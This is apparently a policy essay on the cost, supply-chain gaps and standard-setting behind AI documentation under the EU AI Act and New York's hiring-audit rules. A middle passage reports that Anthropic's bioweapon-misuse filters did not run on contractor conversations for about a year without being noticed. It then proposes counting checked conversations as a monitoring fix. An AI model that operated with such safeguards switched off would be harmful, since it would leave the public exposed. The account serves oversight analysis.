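Good documentation costs money mainly because of the tests behind it. For the hiring tool, suppose two recruiters each spend four minutes grading each of the 4,000 applications:

4,000 × 2 × 4 minutes = 533 hours

At €30 an hour, this test costs €16,000, which is a much heavier expense for a company with two customers than for one with 200. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, which is less than half the cost of this one test.

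An association of small software companies could share the expense by grading one set of job applications for all its members. It would have to keep the applications secret and run the tests itself, or members could train their tools on the answers. The applications should also resemble those each tool will receive, so a set from supermarkets would be of little use for testing a tool for hiring nurses.

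Small size is a poor general excuse, though. AI21 Labs and Writer are much smaller than Google and Meta, but scored far higher on the transparency index. Wan and colleagues also found that companies scored considerably higher when they wrote their own reports and worked with the researchers to improve them, so effort seems to matter more than wealth.

### Information that never reaches the deployer

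The supermarket buys its hiring tool from a software company, which builds it on another company's language model. The software company can't tell the supermarket whether the model was trained on biased hiring records unless the model's developer discloses this. That is especially unlikely, since Wan and colleagues found that training data was among the topics developers disclosed least about.

To pass information down the supply chain, the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to set out in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Providers can cite this rule in negotiations, but a firm with 30 employees can't easily make a giant supplier change its standard contract.

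If the supplier won't help, the company can still measure how often the model misreads a CV but won't learn why. Large buyers have more bargaining power. For example, a government that buys software for hundreds of offices can refuse products that lack adequate documentation.

New York's law makes the employer responsible for the audit, although the vendor often has more of the data. The city's rules therefore let several employers rely on one audit of their combined data. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data. Sharing an audit is cheaper and gives the auditor more cases, but a combined average can hide the fact that the tool works badly for one employer.

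### Documents that go out of date

Anthropic's risk report covered the period up to 15 July 2026 and came out on 14 August. METR published its first review on 20 October, when the models were at least three months old. Brinsa points out that companies can already be using a newer model internally, perhaps to help build its successor, while the public is still reading about the previous one.

A description can also be wrong without an update. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon were not running on contractors' conversations. Anthropic, which disclosed the case in the same risk report, did not notice during that time, and outsiders who read about the filters had no way of knowing that some conversations bypassed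 them.

Software can catch both problems if designers connect the documents to the running system. The hiring tool could compare its own version number with the one on the latest test report, and warn the supermarket if they differ. A filter could count the conversations it checks each day, and the system could alert an engineer if the filter had checked only 60,000 out of 100,000. These comparisons are easy because the computer already has both numbers. They don't show whether the test was good or whether the filter catches what it should.

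### Box-ticking

Automation also makes it easier to produce documents that nobody has thought about. A language model can write a fluent paragraph under every heading of ISO/IEC 12792 in a few minutes, even if no one has tested the product. A scheme that only checks whether each entry exists would accept those paragraphs.

Organisations can also carry out a required check carefully and still miss the main problem. New York's audits compare how a tool treats applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity, but don't have to cover age. The hiring tool could go through a thorough audit every year without anyone learning that it misses older applicants more than twice as often as younger ones.

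Rules can make token compliance harder by requiring facts that a company can't supply without doing the work. For example, a company might have to report, "We tested 4,000 applications and missed 153 of 1,600 suitable applicants." This requirement is especially useful if an inspector can ask for the 153 applications. An authority with few staff could choose 20 companies at random each year and repeat one test from each file. It would learn more this way than by reading 2,000 files, and every company would know that it might be chosen.

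Shorter lists would help too. A company that has to fill in 60 headings will probably give each one the same modest attention. If it had to fill in only ten, including error rates by group and known failures, its customers would be more likely to read the entries.

### Who writes the standards, and who may read them

Some obstacles arise before a company has written anything, such as having to pay for the standards that explain how to comply. For a software company, the price is small compared with the cost of testing, but it may deter a journalist who wants to know what the company should have done.

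In March 2024, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The European Commission therefore accepts that it must disclose them, but only once it has cited them in the Official Journal. Until then, following a standard has no legal effect, so the Commission doesn't regard the standard as law. The Commission had not cited any standard for the AI Act when it gave this explanation.

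The European Commission was replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, had complained that a few large companies dominated the drafting of the AI standards and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants declare their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

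The Commission answered that the standards bodies are private organisations, and that it monitors their work but does not control the technical content. Seven of its officials were registered observers on the drafting committee, JTC 21. It said it held no documents showing the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert. The standards bodies' rules restrict working documents to the organisations involved. The Commission added that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and that anyone could comment on a complete draft during the public enquiry.

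The enquiry is a real safeguard, but it comes after the committee has settled the main choices. Parliaments publish bills while people can still influence them, and a text that will create a presumption of conformity deserves similar treatment. It is also odd that officials who attend the meetings can't look up who employs the people drafting the text.

The Commission addressed the balance of interests by citing a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The full results are on the closed platform. "Independents" could include consultants who work for technology companies, so the complaint asked for their clients' names. A count of experts also doesn't measure influence, since an expert whose employer pays her to attend every meeting can do more than a volunteer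 who attends two a year.

Some outside groups do have influence. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and a consumer organisation has experts in every working group. The EU gives the consumer organisation an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, though most of the standards this money covers are unrelated to AI.

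The Commission rejected the idea of applying the rules for its own expert groups, which bar members with a conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of technical knowledge. That is a good argument against banning such people, but a rule that every expert must declare employers and clients would exclude nobody. The Commission's remaining objection, that the effect of disclosure on the standards bodies' business model would need assessing, is a reason to carry out that assessment.

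### Late standards

The Commission first requested the AI standards in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced the request with an amended version in 2025. In February 2025, 18 months before the main duties were due to start, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found basic problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover.

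Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) explains that legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly to give companies the standards and guidelines first. According to its July 2026 list, member states had approved only the standard on quality management. The consultation on logging was to run until 20 August, 18 days after the duties were originally due to apply to stand-alone systems. Consultations on bias and on data quality were expected to begin in September.

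Companies could have complied without the standards, which are voluntary, because the Act itself contains the requirements. But a provider would then have had to work out alone what "appropriate" accuracy or logging means, and risk an authority disagreeing. Waiting was the sensible choice for a small company without lawyers. A company that had already paid for tests and documentation gained little from being early, while slower competitors got 16 more months.

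The delay also benefits some of the companies that help draft the standards, because they will have to follow them. This gives them an incentive to work slowly. The delay can be explained without stalling, since agreeing on new technical rules across many countries is slow even when everyone wants to finish. But the possibility of stalling is another reason to publish who the drafters work for.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can instead adopt "common specifications", detailed rules of its own that give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning any but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Officials would probably have written common specifications faster, and the public could have read them free of charge. But officials would have had to do without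 much of the industry's technical knowledge, or get it through consultations, which also take time.
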